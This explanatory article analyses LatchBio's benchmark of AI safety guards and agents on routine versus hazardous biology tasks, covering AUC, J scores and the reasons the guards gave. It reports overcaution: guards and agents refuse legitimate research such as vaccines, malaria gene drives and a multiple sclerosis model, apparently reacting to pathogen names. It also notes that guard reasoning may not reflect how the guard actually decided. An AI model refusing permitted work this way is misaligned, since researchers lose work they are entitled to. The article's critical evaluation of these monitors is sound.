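LatchBio ranks the guards mainly by the share of all 73 tasks they classified correctly. Llama Guard 4 came first with 58%, only about three percentage points above a program that accepted everything, which would be right on the 40 routine tasks (55%). LatchBio gives Nemotron's share as roughly 28%, which must be a mistake, because the figures in the table work out to 52%.

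Even Llama Guard 4's advantage is uncertain because there are so few tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its J runs from about 0 to 0.42, so the results are only weak evidence that the guard can tell the two groups apart.

### How to read Shieldstral's score

Shieldstral gives each text a score. To judge such a classifier without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

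AUC = (pairs in which the hazardous item scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / (all pairs)

Suppose two hazardous requests score 0.2 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.1 and 0.4. The hazardous request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one hazardous and one harmless request, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5.

Shieldstral's AUC was 0.41. Of the 1,320 pairs of one hazardous and one benign task, it ranked the hazardous task higher in only about 540. No threshold can make up for this ranking, because lowering the threshold adds false alarms faster than it catches hazards. The threshold that gave the most correct decisions accepted every task.

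LatchBio's description of the ranking as backwards may be too strong. Random scores on these 73 tasks would produce an AUC at least this far from 0.5 about one time in five. The test shows that Shieldstral was little or no help on these tasks, but it does not establish that the model systematically ranks them backwards.

The average scores differ more, at 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for hazardous ones, but three routine tasks with scores near 1 would be enough to produce the higher average. The highest score went to a routine request for tools to edit the *Salmonella* genome, which Llama Guard 4 classed as safe.

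### Guards built for other work

LatchBio acknowledges that most of these guards were not designed to assess biological research, but argues that they should handle such tasks anyway because biological weapons are a central concern for many AI companies.

Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* presents a small general-purpose moderation model and lists no biology test. It warns that the model's reliability depends on how well the training data covers a subject and can drop on very long documents. Both limits apply to LatchBio's tasks, which were specialised and included pasted data files.

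The same page compares guards on five general tests of harmful prompts. Shieldstral had a higher F1 score than Llama Guard 4 on all five, including 84.1% against 51.0% on ToxicChat. On LatchBio's test, however, Llama Guard 4 ranked above Shieldstral. A developer therefore cannot choose a guard for biology by its score on general moderation.

Llama Guard 4 also refuses much less in other settings. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists results from Meta's tests, in which the highest false-positive rate was 11%. Those tests checked answers from a language model and averaged over 13 kinds of harm, so they are not directly comparable with LatchBio's. But the gap between 11% and LatchBio's 55% suggests that something about biological research tasks, or the pasted data, triggers this guard.

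When given long, raw genetic sequences, WildGuard sometimes repeated one phrase or produced made-up strings of DNA letters instead of giving a verdict. These failures don't show how it interprets words.

LatchBio also has an interest in the results, since it offers AI companies audits and simulated attacks through Latch Biosecurity and could gain business from evidence that existing safeguards are inadequate. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author of the benchmark, has described his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration". The team restricts access to most of the tasks, which is sensible for hazardous material but means that few outsiders can check the labels. The results may still be right, but an independent replication would be more useful than further analysis of 73 tasks.

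### Disease names

The guards agreed closely on which routine tasks to refuse. Five of the six refused each of these:

- the *Salmonella* editing tools;
- a gene drive against malaria, which spreads a chosen gene through a mosquito population;
- a DNA construct for a mouse model of multiple sclerosis;
- a study of how a meningitis virus binds to its target.

Four of the six guard models refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that they reacted to pathogen names, which often appear in the models' training text alongside mentions of outbreaks and infection.

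Multiple sclerosis is the most persuasive case because it is not infectious, so there is little reason for a guard that interpreted the task correctly to connect it with a weapon. The other cases are less clear because gene drives and tools for engineering *Salmonella* could be misused, and a strict reviewer might hesitate over either, whatever they were called.

LatchBio did not report how many of the tasks the guards accepted also name a disease. If most of them do, the names alone cannot explain the refusals. To measure the effect of a name, someone would have to change it and keep the rest of the task the same, much as Kim and Kim controlled which words appeared with a stock refusal.

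If LatchBio is right, these are still topic errors, because "malaria" refers to the disease in the refused task. To avoid them, a guard would need to learn that most work on a disease aims to prevent or treat it.

### Stated reasons

Three of the guards also output a category of harm, which was seldom related to biology. Qwen3Guard gave the label "Jailbreak" to an analysis of how flu viruses are related. Llama Guard 4 labelled the Ebola diagnostic test "Code Interpreter Abuse". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines that category as attempts to abuse the software that runs a model's code, for instance by overloading it or breaking out of its restrictions.

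Qwen3Guard classed the malaria gene drive task as "Sexual Content". This may be the closest the test came to showing a wrong-sense error. Gene drives work through inheritance, and many target the fertility or sex of mosquitoes. If the task mentioned either, the guard could have classified a term from reproductive biology by its everyday sense. This is a guess, because LatchBio did not publish the task's text, and the label may have been arbitrary.

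Llama Guard 4 does have a relevant category, "Indiscriminate Weapons", which includes biological weapons. LatchBio reports that the guard chose it 34 times for routine research and 3 times for hazardous tasks. Since 34 is more than the number of routine tasks the guard refused, these must be counts of individual runs. There were 120 runs on routine tasks and 99 on hazardous ones, so

34 / 120 ≈ 28% and 3 / 99 ≈ 3%

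The guard's J would be about −0.25 on this category alone. The routine tasks it labelled as weapons included vaccines for Ebola and mpox.

Llama Guard 4 flagged most of the hazardous tasks it caught as code abuse. LatchBio thinks these flags were triggered by the presence of a script or sequence file in the request. If so, the guard's 76% recall depends little on any understanding of biology. Correcting the mistaken code-abuse labels would reduce false alarms but could also eliminate most of that recall, and a developer would discover the loss only by testing on hazardous tasks again.

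### A guard that writes out its reasoning

Reasoning about the whole request seemed a promising remedy in the tests of alarming words, and gpt-oss-safeguard allows a closer look at this approach. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning before deciding whether a text breaks a policy supplied by the developer.

The guard's reasoning usually covered the right subject, with "dual-use" appearing in 68% to 81% of runs and references to the policy in 72% to 82%. Yet in 84% of the runs on hazardous tasks, it concluded that the work was harmless. In one case, it described the work as normal based on the stated purpose, without analysing the data that contradicted that purpose.

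The guard made the opposite error on the malaria gene drive task. It classed the work as defensive, but LatchBio's policy exempts defensive work only if it gives no meaningful help towards a weapon or a dangerous pathogen. The guard cited this condition, treated a specific engineering design as meaningful help, and flagged the task. The policy's wording therefore probably contributed to the false alarm.

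LatchBio also compared the length of the reasoning in correct and incorrect runs. The table gives the median number of words.

| | Guard flagged the task | Guard accepted the task |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tasks | 343 (correct) | 141 (wrong) |
| Routine tasks | 321 (wrong) | 202 (correct) |

LatchBio suggests that longer reasoning helps the guard find hidden threats but also gives it more chances to reason its way to refusing harmless work. In the figures, the guard simply reasoned longer when it flagged a task than when it accepted one, whether or not the decision was correct. Making it reason longer might therefore raise both recall and false alarms, as lowering a threshold does. But the guard may write more because it has already found something suspicious, in which case extra length would change little.

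The reasoning may not reflect how the guard reached its decision. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not match the policy. It also says that OpenAI adapted the guard from an existing model without additional biological data. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform this guard when it is given only a policy.

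These results are therefore a poor guide to OpenAI's own biology monitor, which applies a detailed taxonomy. They do show that reasoning cannot make up for missing expertise. Most large models know enough ordinary language to work out that a "strain" is a muscle injury. But recognising a hazard in a data file may take an analysis that a specialist would do with software, which a guard that only reads text cannot run.

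### Agents that reason before they act

Agents can open files and run programs, so they have a better chance of finding a hidden hazard. In a second version of the benchmark, Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether someone should accept each task, not to do the task themselves. The researchers found early signs that reasoning helped. GPT-5.5 and Grok refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do the work.

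That is a gain of only one to three tasks out of 46, and the false alarms seem to have grown more. With one harness, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model rejected another 20%. The model saw only the tasks that passed the filter, so it rejected a third of those it could judge:

20 / (100 − 40) ≈ 33%

When asked to do the work, the model declined about 7% of the tasks that passed the filter. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different harnesses. Still, asking a model whether to accept a task on biosecurity grounds may itself encourage suspicion, so the higher refusal rate under that question need not reflect better judgement.

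Stronger evidence came in September 2026, when LatchBio tested a new version of Grok 4.6. It was the only model so far to get more than half of both groups right, and it did so in every harness. Nearly all its refusals came from the model, not a filter. LatchBio found that the model checked the files against the stated purpose and assessed what the work would produce. For instance, it would help neutralise a toxin but refuse to help redesign one.

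xAI, the company that develops Grok, responded the same day. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) gives the averages as 59.2% of hazardous tasks refused and 64.8% of routine tasks completed. If every routine task that Grok did not complete was a refusal, its false-positive rate was 35.2% and its J was

0.592 − 0.352 = 0.24

Grok's J is clearly better than the negative values in the original study. Grok is still far from reliable, since it missed about two in five hazards and failed to complete about a third of the legitimate work. Llama Guard 4 had a similar J of 0.21, but it was tested on fewer tasks and its reasons mostly had nothing to do with biology. Grok's reported reasons concerned the biology, so its score is more likely to hold on new tasks.

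The test does not isolate the effect of reasoning. LatchBio found that this version did much better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6, which could presumably reason too. xAI mentions training Grok to infer the intent and risk of a task, among other safeguards, but does not say what it changed between versions. The improvement may be due as much to that training as to reasoning. Separating the two would require running the same version with more and less reasoning, as Zhou and colleagues did for word senses.

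xAI also takes a different view of the costs. It considers the risk from refusing legitimate biology "equally serious" to the risk of aiding malicious use, because refusals can delay work such as the detection of outbreaks. OpenAI, by contrast, openly favoured recall over precision in its 2025 monitor. A company with xAI's priorities has more reason to let the model examine a task before anything blocks it, and must then rely more heavily on the model's own judgement.
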